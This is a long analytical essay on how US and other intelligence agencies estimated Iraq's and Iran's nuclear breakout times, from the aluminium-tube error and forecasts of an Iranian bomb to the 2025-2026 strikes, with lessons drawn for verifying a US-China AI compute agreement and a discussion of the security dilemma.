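Energy agreed with the majority that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but for different reasons. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought that the tubes showed a revived programme, and said they wouldn't have reached that conclusion without them. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but thought that other signs, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, were enough. The phrase "most agencies" therefore covered two groups, each relying on evidence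 that the other considered insufficient.

Readers outside the government saw even less of this uncertainty. One judgement in the classified text begins "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts on weapons of mass destruction (WMD). In the CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), this became "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts".

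### What the tubes were for

The facts about the tubes were mostly available before the war. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the ones Iraq had used in its Nasser 81 rocket, and Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996 that it made that rocket from the same alloy. The Army centre responsible for conventional weapons nevertheless told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts didn't know the Nasser's dimensions. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

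The tubes would have made poor centrifuges. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that they could enrich uranium, but Iraq's prototype from before the Gulf War had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make material for one bomb a year, and it had ordered enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no state seeking nuclear weapons had ever run that many. Analysts treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority for Iraq, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27.

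After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, with roughly 1,000 or more people, searched the country under the former weapons inspectors David Kay and then Charles Duelfer. Duelfer's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) found that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991, that Iraq's ability to rebuild it then decayed steadily, and that there was no sign of a concerted effort to restart it. It also found that the tubes were for rockets. The group attributed oddities such as specifications tighter than a rocket needs largely to frightened engineers, some of whom had tightened the figures to look effective or to avoid blame for inaccurate rockets. Iraq already had 500 tons of thicker aluminium shafts, a better size for centrifuges, and was using them to make rockets.

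The group did find signs of nuclear ambition. Senior Iraqis assumed that Saddam would restart the programme once the UN lifted its sanctions, and in the late 1990s he raised the pay of former nuclear staff to keep them. Duelfer also cautioned that when his investigators reported "no evidence", they might sometimes have failed to recognise it. Still, the investigators' side controlled the country and they could question its leaders, so their findings are far better than any outside estimate.

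### How the first error led to the second

Analysts who had missed a hidden programme were right to conclude that Iraq could hide one. By Bayes' rule, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no programme exists if the search would probably have missed one anyway. The discovery in 1991 was good evidence that inspections in the 1980s, which covered only declared material, had been unlikely to detect a hidden programme.

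The earlier underestimate was weaker evidence about the years after 1991, when inspectors could go almost anywhere and had forced Iraq to admit what it had hidden. Their departure in 1998 lowered the chance of catching a new project, so there was some reason to worry. But inspectors returned in late 2002, and the IAEA then agreed with the State and Energy Departments about the aluminum tubes, though few analysts at the CIA or DIA changed their minds.

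The analysts also treated Iraq's denial as evidence of a nuclear programme. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story to disguise their nuclear purpose. But an observation can make a hidden programme more likely only if the opposite observation would have made it less likely. If an admission would have been evidence of a programme, a denial could not be evidence of one too, although it might reasonably have counted for very little. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the Robb-Silberman commission that only specific information from a well-placed, reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Such a source was unlikely to appear, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop.

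Other errors in the wider estimate made the case look stronger than it was. The agencies more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the imagery analysts didn't know this and interpreted some of the additional movement they saw as new chemical weapons activity. Analysts also based one judgment on another without carrying over the doubts about the first. Their confidence about chemical weapons rested partly on their confidence about biological weapons, which depended on a source code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

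The commission found a further cause that is familiar from the Soviet case. Analysts knew that American troops would soon face whatever Iraq had, and so they leaned towards the worst case. They didn't tell their readers. (When the CIA's counterterrorism staff wrote an equally aggressive paper on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, they labelled it as such.)

Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence reached a similar conclusion. It criticised thin, poorly checked human sources and a public dossier that left out the warnings in the underlying assessments. Butler also thought that British assessments had tended to overreact to earlier mistakes, which risked turning worst-case estimates into the accepted view. British analysts were more careful than the American majority about the tubes, though, and noted that they had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme.

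### Why Iraq could not prove a negative

Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991, after deciding to hide much of what it had. Because no inspectors watched and Iraq's leaders had ordered staff to erase evidence of the biological programme, Iraq later had little evidence that the weapons were gone, and its disarmament could not be verified.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the trap Iraq then faced. Disclosing more proved that its earlier declarations were false and made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The clearest example is Kamil's defection in 1995, after which Iraq handed over many documents and, according to the Iraq Survey Group, made more complete declarations. But the inspectors had just learned how much Iraq had concealed for four years, and they became more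 suspicious of everything else it told them.

Saddam also had trouble making his own officials cooperate. *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, notes that officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. They had spent years lying to inspectors and feared punishment for mistakes. An outside analyst could not easily tell whether an evasive official was protecting a programme or himself.

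A different account holds that Saddam wanted to leave doubt about whether Iraq had unconventional weapons. His principal enemy was Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s and would have seen it as weaker without them. One of his generals later called the strategy "deterrence by doubt", a phrase that appears in *FBI: Saddam Feared Iran More Than U.S. Attack*, a collection of press reports. On this view, he tried to satisfy the inspectors while leaving enough ambiguity to worry Iran, and the United States took that ambiguity as a sign that he had the weapons.

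The evidence for a deliberate bluff is mixed. According to Fox News, FBI notes from Saddam's imprisonment in 2004 record him saying that he kept inspectors out mainly because they would have shown Iran where Iraq was vulnerable. That is a reason to hide ordinary military weakness, and it doesn't require pretending to have a bomb. Duelfer warns that Saddam had no incentive to talk to his interrogator except to shape his legacy. The dilemma that Braut-Hegghammer describes explains Iraq's behaviour without a bluff, though fear of Iran probably made openness less attractive still. (A later section discusses why a weak state may gain by hiding its weakness.)

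### Politics, poor sources or a reasonable guess

Some critics blame political pressure for the overestimate. The Robb-Silberman commission found no case in which analysts changed a judgement because of it, and the analysts all denied having done so. The timing supports them on the tubes, since the CIA had reached its view by the middle of 2001, before the September 11 attacks and the push for war. But people do not always notice what influences them, and the approach of war may have discouraged doubt. One official at the meeting on the 2002 estimate recalled that the Energy Department had not wanted to deny, just before a war, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission also had no authority to investigate how the Bush administration used the intelligence.

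Poor collection certainly contributed. *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (PBS NewsHour, 2004) reports that Duelfer thought analysts lacked "ground truth" because the United States had little contact with Iraq and few sources inside it. Better sources would have helped with the judgement on biological weapons, which depended heavily on Curveball. They mattered less to the nuclear judgement, because analysts could have settled the main question about the tubes by measuring them and comparing the results with the 1996 declaration.

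The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the case closely, argued that the general inference was reasonable. Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors even though his country suffered greatly for it, and the simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide. Jervis mainly faulted the agencies for being far too certain, and thought that better analysis would have made them less sure without reversing their conclusion. The INR dissent is good evidence for this, because INR's analysts had the same information and did not rely on the tubes, yet even they thought that Saddam was trying to preserve some ability to build a bomb. Jervis's account of the estimate as a whole is the most convincing, although the mistake about the tubes was worse than overconfidence.

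It is less clear that an estimate expressing more doubt would have prevented the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. If the second group is right, the timelines mattered less than the attention they received suggests. Duck of Minerva published the opposing argument, that Washington invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme. According to the estimate as written, Iraq was already unlikely to have a bomb before 2007 unless it obtained foreign material.

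### Chips and know-how

Iraq's trouble with its declarations could easily recur under an AI agreement. If China signed in good faith and later had to correct its count of smuggled chips, the other side would learn that more chips existed and that the first count had been unreliable. An analyst who remembered Iraq might take the correction as an admission of cheating. A state that wanted credit for destroying chips would also need to let the other side watch the destruction.

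Analysts who subtract known chips from the number ever made risk repeating the error made about Iraq's chemical weapons. The 2002 estimate allowed for as much as 500 tons of them, based largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and its capacity to produce them. The gaps were real, but Iraq had no such stockpile. Similarly, the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced are not evidence of a hidden cluster. Chip makers' sales records do at least limit how large one could be, whereas no supplier's records could have shown how much nerve agent Iraq had made.

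The intended use of chips is also harder to judge than that of tubes. The tubes fitted a rocket better than a centrifuge, so a careful engineer could tell which use was more likely, but the same chip can both serve a chatbot and train a forbidden model. An analyst who argued from what a purchase could be used for, as the CIA did, would find grounds for suspicion in every data centre. If a government increased its satellite surveillance of a rival's data centres without telling the analysts who count the activity there, they would mistake more pictures for more activity, as happened in 2002.

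The Iraq Survey Group found that the skills of Iraq's nuclear scientists decayed after 1991, as many moved to other work or left the country and the laboratories stayed closed. AI researchers under an agreement could keep most of their skills without breaking any rule, because they would still have permitted models to work on. A breakout estimate that assumed their know-how would fade as Iraq's did would be too long. Keeping a team together would also look suspicious. The 2002 estimate listed Iraq's efforts to retain and reassemble its nuclear staff as evidence of a revived programme, and a government that kept its best AI researchers on one payroll in case the agreement collapsed would give its rival the same kind of evidence.

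Iraq was also a defeated country that had to admit inspectors, and the United States could eventually invade it and see what was there. Neither China nor the United States would accept inspections as intrusive as those of the 1990s without a very strong reason, and neither could safely invade the other to check. An analyst who overestimated a rival's covert AI project might therefore never learn of the mistake, and the rival might have no way to correct it.

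## Iran: forty years of changing estimates

People have been forecasting an Iranian nuclear bomb since 1984, and most of the dates they gave have passed. Iran has never tested a weapon. Nobody has been able to search the country and question its leaders, as the Iraq Survey Group did in Iraq, so nobody knows for certain how close it came. The forecasts are well documented, with estimated times falling from as much as 15 years to less than a week, then rising to about a year.

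| Date | Who | Event forecast | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1984 | *Jane's Defence Weekly* | A bomb | 2 years |
| 1992 | Robert Gates, CIA director | "A serious problem" | 3 to 5 years |
| February 1993 | James Woolsey, CIA director | A bomb | 8 to 10 years |
| 1995 | Benjamin Netanyahu, Israeli parliamentarian | Ability to make a bomb | 3 to 5 years |
| 1995 | US defence secretary and Israeli prime minister | A bomb | 7 to 15 years |
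| 2005 | US agencies | A bomb | Unlikely before 2010 to 2015 |
| 2007 | US agencies | Ability to make enough uranium for a bomb | 2010 to 2015 |
| March 2009 | Israeli military intelligence | Means to build a crude device | 1 year |
| Early 2015 | White House | Uranium for one bomb | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016, under the nuclear deal | US government | Uranium for one bomb | At least 1 year |
| March 2022 | State Department | Uranium for one bomb | As little as 1 week |
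| July 2024 | Antony Blinken, secretary of state | Uranium for one bomb | 1 to 2 weeks |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Uranium for one bomb | Probably under 1 week |
| June 2025, before the strikes | US agencies | A finished bomb | 3 to 6 months |
| After the strikes, and still in May 2026 | US agencies | A finished bomb | 9 months to 1 year |

### Early warnings, 1984 to 1997

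According to Zenko's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, *Jane's* relied on press reports from the Persian Gulf and based its 1984 figure on the shortest time in which West German firms could finish a power reactor at Bushehr. An IAEA spokesman said the claim had no foundation. The US State Department said that the reactors needed at least two to three more years and weren't well suited to a weapons programme. The reactor first ran in May 2011, 27 years after the forecast.

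*Jane's* was wrong about the route as well as the date. According to an IAEA working document that Zenko cites, Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, decided that same month to restart the country's nuclear programme. Iran went on to seek enrichment technology on the black market, which an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed in August 2002. For 18 years, public warnings gave dates that were too early, while the most important part of the programme remained secret.

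American politicians and officials began warning about Iran in 1992. That year a task force of House Republicans claimed "98 percent certainty" that Iran already had virtually all the components for two or three working weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*, a timeline of such predictions. No such components have come to light since. Gates said more vaguely that Iran might not be a problem yet but could be a serious one in three to five years. Nobody can tell whether that forecast was right, because an enrichment programme that never produces a bomb is a serious problem too. A leaked Pentagon strategy paper from the same year described seven scenarios for future conflicts and hardly mentioned Iran.

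Lists of failed predictions often date Netanyahu's first warning to 1992 also. The Christian Science Monitor used that date and later corrected it to 1995. Woolsey, who followed Gates at the CIA, gave a longer estimate of eight to ten years in 1993, but said foreign help could shorten it.

In 1995 the US and Israeli governments disagreed in public about how soon Iran could have a nuclear weapon. The Forward's *With Each New Assessment, Iran's Nuclear Clock Is Reset*, a 2009 review, quotes a senior Israeli official who estimated "more or less five years" unless a foreign power intervened. Clinton administration officials qualified this estimate and gave their own. The US defence secretary, William Perry, then met the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in Jerusalem, and they announced that they agreed on seven to 15 years. Both sides probably found such a wide range easier to accept than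 a narrow one. Its upper end was 2010. By 1997 experts were telling the *Monitor* that Iran was eight or ten years away, because American pressure on its suppliers had slowed the programme.

### The estimates of 2005 and 2007

In the mid-1990s, US agencies settled on an estimate that Iran was five to ten years from a nuclear weapon. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, note that the National Intelligence Estimates of 2001 and 2005 kept the same interval, so the projected date slipped by a year each year. One observer called it a "rolling estimate".

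If Iran would need five to ten years from the start of a serious effort, and it hasn't started, the figure should stay the same, just as the CIA's five to seven years for Iraq did in 1997. But the 2005 estimate stated with high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons, and it reportedly rested on the assumption that the programme was going at full speed without major technical obstacles. On that assumption, a decade of work should have shortened the remaining time by a decade. Either the earlier estimates were too short or Iran had not been working at full speed, and the wording of the 2005 estimate did not allow for either possibility.

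The agencies said that Iran was unlikely to have a weapon *before* the early to middle part of the next decade. Many readers treated this earliest likely date as the expected date.

In December 2007 the agencies published a summary that changed their assessment of Iran's intentions but barely changed their estimate of its capability. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in autumn 2003 because of international pressure, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such estimates, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole weapons programme. The agencies thought Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, close to the dates in the 2005 estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought this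 was unlikely before 2013.

According to a CIA case study of the estimate, a footnote defined the weapons programme as design work, weaponization (turning the uranium into a working weapon) and *covert* conversion and enrichment. The halt therefore did not cover the declared plant at Natanz, where Iran was learning to enrich uranium, the hardest part of building a bomb. Goodman and Bowen thought "suspension" a better word than "halt", and objected that the split between military and civil work glossed over the fact that enrichment serves both. President Bush complained that the estimate had a big impact, "and not a good one". Most headlines were about the halt, which mattered most for judging whether Iran was building a bomb, but the continued enrichment mattered most for breakout time.

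### Uranium for a bomb, and the bomb

From 2015 American officials mostly quoted breakout time, which for Iran covers only the time needed to produce enough uranium for a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also gives the agencies' estimates for the remaining steps. Combining the two sets of figures gives a result that the public debate mostly missed.

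When the nuclear negotiations ended in 2015, the agencies thought that Iran would need about a year to build the weapon itself and could do so while enriching the uranium. The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to 12. By these estimates, it did not change the time to a finished bomb, which was about 12 months either way because building the weapon would take that long.

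The nuclear deal was still valuable because weapon design can go on in a few laboratories that inspectors have never seen. If Iran had done that work first, in secret, it would then have needed only two to three months of enrichment without the deal, but a year with it. The deal's value therefore depended on how likely Iran was to do the secret work early, which breakout estimates don't measure.

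The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. Breakout time fell to about a week by 2022, as Iran installed better centrifuges and built up uranium enriched to 60 percent. In April 2022 the estimate for the other steps in building a weapon was still about a year. A State Department official said that figure was based on Iran's "fastest reasonable path" to filling its knowledge gaps, so it was a cautious estimate, not a median. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, told Congress that those steps would take several months, but did not explain why. US intelligence agencies reported in 2024 that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, then left that sentence out of later reports.

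US officials said that breakout time under a revived deal would be shorter than the original 12 months, because Iranian engineers had learned to run more advanced centrifuges in the meantime. An AI agreement that lapsed and then resumed would have the same problem, probably in a worse form, because the parties could lock up the chips again but not the methods their researchers had found.

### June 2025: a week, six months or three years

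By the middle of 2025 several official figures were circulating, and politicians quoted whichever suited them. The DIA had told Congress in May that Iran probably needed less than a week to make enough uranium for one bomb. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters, citing sources, reported in May 2026 that US agencies had estimated the time to a finished weapon at about three to six months. CNN reported in June 2025 that the agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target of its choosing. On 13 June, the day Israel attacked, Prime Minister Netanyahu said Iran could have a weapon within a year and perhaps within a few months.

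Estimates of one week and three years could both have been right, because they could refer to different achievements. Having enough uranium for one bomb is different from having a crude device that a state could test or put in a truck, or a warhead small and tough enough for a missile. Specialists use the word latency for a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes latency as a spectrum that includes skills as well as plants, with no agreed point at which a country acquires it. Any single estimate therefore depends on which point the estimator chooses.

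The American and Israeli governments disagreed much more about intent. US intelligence assessed publicly in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, later said that the agency had no information at that time showing a systematic effort to build one. Israeli officials argued that Iran had secretly begun work on the weapon itself. If the US assessment was right, the "three to six months" would begin only once Khamenei gave an order, which he had not done.

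### The damage

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in, striking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Estimates of the damage differed as widely as the estimates of breakout time had. A leaked preliminary DIA assessment estimated that the strikes had set the programme back a few months. The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon settled on an estimate of one to two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs*, later strategy documents also differ, with the 2025 National Security Strategy saying the strikes "significantly degraded" the programme and the 2026 National Defense Strategy saying they "obliterated" it.

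Some of this was salesmanship, but the officials were also answering different questions. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant takes years, but making one bomb from uranium already enriched to 60 percent doesn't require one. Slattery and colleagues report that after the strikes the agencies lengthened their estimate for a finished weapon from three to six months to nine months to a year. The midpoints of those ranges imply a delay of about six months.

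The gain was so small because of Iran's enriched uranium. At the inspectors' last estimate, Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and the strikes are not thought to have destroyed it. Based on Iran Watch's figures for a secret site, about 300 centrifuges, which would fit in a small industrial building, could turn such material into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a month.

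Nobody outside Iran can say exactly where the uranium is. The IAEA believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that puts 265 to 287 kilograms there, or 60 to 65 percent of the total, with up to 80 kilograms at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. US agencies reportedly think that Iranian staff can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant surveillance. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the material was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it.

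States that threatened to destroy each other's data centres, as in the scenario Barnett and Scher describe, would face this difficulty too. A strike on a data centre would destroy the largest and most visible part of a project, but the weights of its best model could survive on a few easily carried drives.

### The 2026 war and the inspection gap

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing Khamenei. President Trump listed preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon among the war's aims. Two months later, the estimate was still nine months to a year, according to Slattery and colleagues. American strikes had mainly targeted conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely destroy. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of the programme, told Slattery and colleagues that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its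 nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach.

David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thought that Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists might have done more, because know-how, unlike knowledge, can be destroyed. Losing know-how makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. It could also mean that the official estimate is too short, though nobody has published a figure for the effect.

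The fighting resumed after a truce in April and a memorandum in June in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. In July, US analysts thought the two countries were stuck between peace and war and that strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, and a deputy foreign minister said inspectors would stay out of the bombed sites until the war permanently ended.

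By then inspectors had not verified the 60 percent uranium for 17 months. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet, notes that the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks. The gap was longer than US agencies thought Iran would need to produce a finished bomb. Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

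Other evidence is more reassuring. American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The Arms Control Association, using satellite images from the months after the 2025 strikes, thought that Natanz and Fordow were probably inoperable, though work continued at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Stephen, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (16 November 2026), found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap to move towards a weapon. But satellites would have little chance of spotting a few hundred centrifuges indoors, so their failure to find any should only slightly lower the probability that they exist.

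Meanwhile Iran's reasons for wanting a bomb seem to have grown. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said on Iranian television that he would support building a bomb if he could go back to the 1990s, according to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* by the Israeli research institute INSS. By June 2026 Western officials reportedly thought a covert attempt had become more likely, and Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* made a similar argument in September. In November a former adviser to the supreme leader suggested enriching to 90 percent for propulsion, though this wasn't an official decision.

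Suppose, for illustration, that the strikes raised the median time to a bomb from 4.5 months to 10.5, that the uncertainty is as wide as in the AI example, and that detecting and answering an attempt takes eight months. The chance that an attempt beats the response then falls from about 86 percent to 30, so the strikes would have reduced the overall danger unless they made an attempt nearly three times as likely. If the loss of inspectors also lengthened detection and response to 12 months, that chance would be 60 percent, and making an attempt about one and a half times as likely would cancel the gain.

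### Why the figures moved

The estimates changed partly because Iran's program did. Iran had no working enrichment plant in the 1990s, thousands of centrifuges by 2010, a small stock of enriched uranium under the 2015 nuclear deal and a large one by 2025. Other governments were also trying to slow the program they were forecasting. They pressed suppliers to refuse Iran's orders, imposed sanctions, and sabotaged equipment, most famously with Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. A five-year forecast was not necessarily a bad one if it led governments to take steps that stretched the time to ten years.

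However, anyone whose prediction fails can claim that intervention stopped it from coming true, so the claim needs checking. If an early warning was sound and intervention then prevented the outcome, inspectors should later have found a programme that had come close to a bomb. When the IAEA investigated in 2003, it found almost two decades of concealed work but no plant that could have produced a bomb's worth of uranium. Pressure on suppliers may explain some of that, but it doesn't justify Netanyahu's 1995 forecast that Iran would be able to make a bomb by 2000.

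People who gave estimates also had reasons to alarm or to reassure. American and Israeli agencies worked from the same raw data, according to The Forward, but Israel's public estimates were consistently shorter. Albright told the newspaper in 2009 that Israel's estimate was "always one year away", though he thought its technical analysts were honest. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, said that people who might be attacked look at the worst possible scenario, while analysts in a distant institute can look at the probable one. If Brom is right, much of the gap between the two countries' estimates came from different rules for choosing a point in the same range. People who hear one figure from each country will think that the two disagree about the facts.

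The deal's supporters had incentives too. A short breakout time before 2015 made the one year under the deal look like a large improvement, so they had little reason to stress that the total time to a bomb would not change.

Another explanation concerns how weapons programmes are run. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, points out that all seven states that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. Hymans largely blames management. Rulers who interfere, set impossible deadlines and reward loyalty over competence, he argues, drive out the professional habits such projects need. Iran had taken 25 years just to begin accumulating uranium enriched to 20 percent, and Hymans thought it might need a very long time to build a bomb, or never manage it. Hibbs (2013),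 reviewing the book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, agrees that how leaders organise their nuclear assets will probably decide whether they succeed.

The count mixes several causes, since some of the later projects ended because of war or a change of policy, not only bad management. Iran's record since 2012 also weakens the argument. Iran reached 60 percent enrichment in 2021, and by the next year it could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb in about a week. That is a competent enrichment programme, whatever one thinks of its first 25 years. Iran still has no bomb, as Hymans expected, but if US intelligence is right about Khamenei, the main reason was that he didn't order one.

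According to The Wilson Quarterly (2012), Hymans also warned that an external attack was the one thing that might let a regime such as Iran's succeed despite its poor organisation, because nationalist feeling can partly make up for it. His example was Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor. It is too early to say whether the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 will have the same effect.

### Bad forecasts and misread ones

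Most of the warnings before 2002 were bad forecasts. *Jane's* misjudged what a power reactor was for, the House task force was nearly certain of something for which no evidence has appeared, and the estimates of three to five years expired with no enrichment plant running. The longer official estimates of the 1990s did better mainly because they were vaguer. All of these estimates came from people who had very little information. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer, sold centrifuge technology to Iran at least twice, and The Forward reports that American intelligence missed the sales.

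The 2007 capability forecast has held up well. The agencies said that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, and by early 2015 the White House estimated that it would need only two to three months to do so. Iran had not made the uranium, but the forecast was about whether it could. By then, IAEA inspections of the declared plants had made the technical evidence much better.

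The breakout figures from 2015 to 2025 are conditional in the same way. "Less than a week" meant that the uranium for a bomb would be ready in under a week if Iran's leaders decided to produce it and used the declared plants. US intelligence repeatedly judged that they had not made that decision. The many weeks that passed without a bomb therefore don't refute the figure, and it was a mistake to quote it as a countdown to a bomb. Iran never tried to break out, so it is unknown whether the figures were technically accurate. But inspectors measured the inputs until 2025, and those inputs are more trustworthy than anything from the 1990s.

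The estimate of three to six months for a finished bomb deserves less confidence than the estimate of a week for the uranium. It depends on weapon-building skills that inspectors can't count, and it fell by half or more in three years without any public explanation. The estimate after the strikes has the same weakness, and it also depends on a uranium stockpile that nobody has been able to check. Planners who need one number from the Iranian case would do better to use all the estimates, noting the event each one refers to and the condition it assumes.

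### US estimates of other countries

Iran could be a special case, so it helps to compare US intelligence on other nuclear programmes. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery checked US assessments of 16 states suspected of seeking the bomb, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. He found that the United States had overestimated nine of them, including Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to Koch's 2010 magazine article *Weapons grade*. Montgomery later developed the work with Adam Mount in *Misestimation* (2014).

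Nine overestimates out of 16 is a lean, but not an overwhelming one. If the other seven were all underestimates, tossing a coin for each case would produce nine or more overestimates about 40 percent of the time. If some of the seven were accurate, the lean is stronger. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study, called the record uneven, with errors in both directions. More troubling, Montgomery found that the timing of estimates seemed to follow policy. Warnings about North Korea's uranium programme grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations with Washington worsened, although the evidence was thin. This example is open to challenge because North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant in November 2010, a few months after Montgomery presented the research. The early warnings may still have exaggerated how far the work had got.

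Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an article for Good Authority. He used archives and newly declassified files to compare American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Bollfrass found that British and American estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. On this view, Iraq in 2003 was a major exception.

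The two studies probably differ because Montgomery classifies countries, while Bollfrass seems to score individual estimates. If analysts assess a country 20 times and exaggerate twice, Montgomery's method might class the country as overestimated, while Bollfrass's might score the estimates as 90 percent correct. Easy cases, such as correctly judging year after year that a state has no weapons programme, also raise a score based on individual estimates. Montgomery's sample contains only states suspected of wanting a bomb, so it is more relevant to a government that already suspects its rival.

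Bollfrass also found that analysts did worse on large, complex programmes, on those that produced energy as well, and on those that relied heavily on imports. They did better where the IAEA inspected more strictly, even if inspectors checked only the accounts of declared plants. Iran had a large programme with a civil purpose and foreign suppliers, and since June 2025 it has had almost no inspections.

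Montgomery counts Iran among nine overestimates, but that classification also depends on which estimate one picks. Forecasts that Iran would have a bomb by 2000 were too alarming. But Iran was buying centrifuge technology from Khan during the same years, and a count based on what American intelligence had missed would have listed it as an underestimate.

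## The security dilemma when both sides plan for the worst

Stronger states made most of the estimates of Iraq's and Iran's breakout times. Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, each party would estimate the other's breakout time and watch how the other acted on its own estimate. One state's precaution could look to the other like a threat, even if both meant to comply.

### Safety at someone else's expense

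Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, which describes groups that live alongside one another with no authority above them. Each fears attack and gathers power to protect itself, even if no group wants anything that belongs to another. This makes the others less secure and drives them to "prepare for the worst", which gives the first group a reason to gather still more power.

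Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. One of its examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping routes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

Jervis also uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and everyone eats well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit, and voicing that doubt makes the others more likely to leave. The prisoner's dilemma is harsher, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

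Fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, according to Jervis. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Under an AI agreement, the response window provides this margin of safety. A state with a two-year window can ignore many ambiguous signs that it couldn't ignore with a three-month window.

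### Attack, defence and telling them apart

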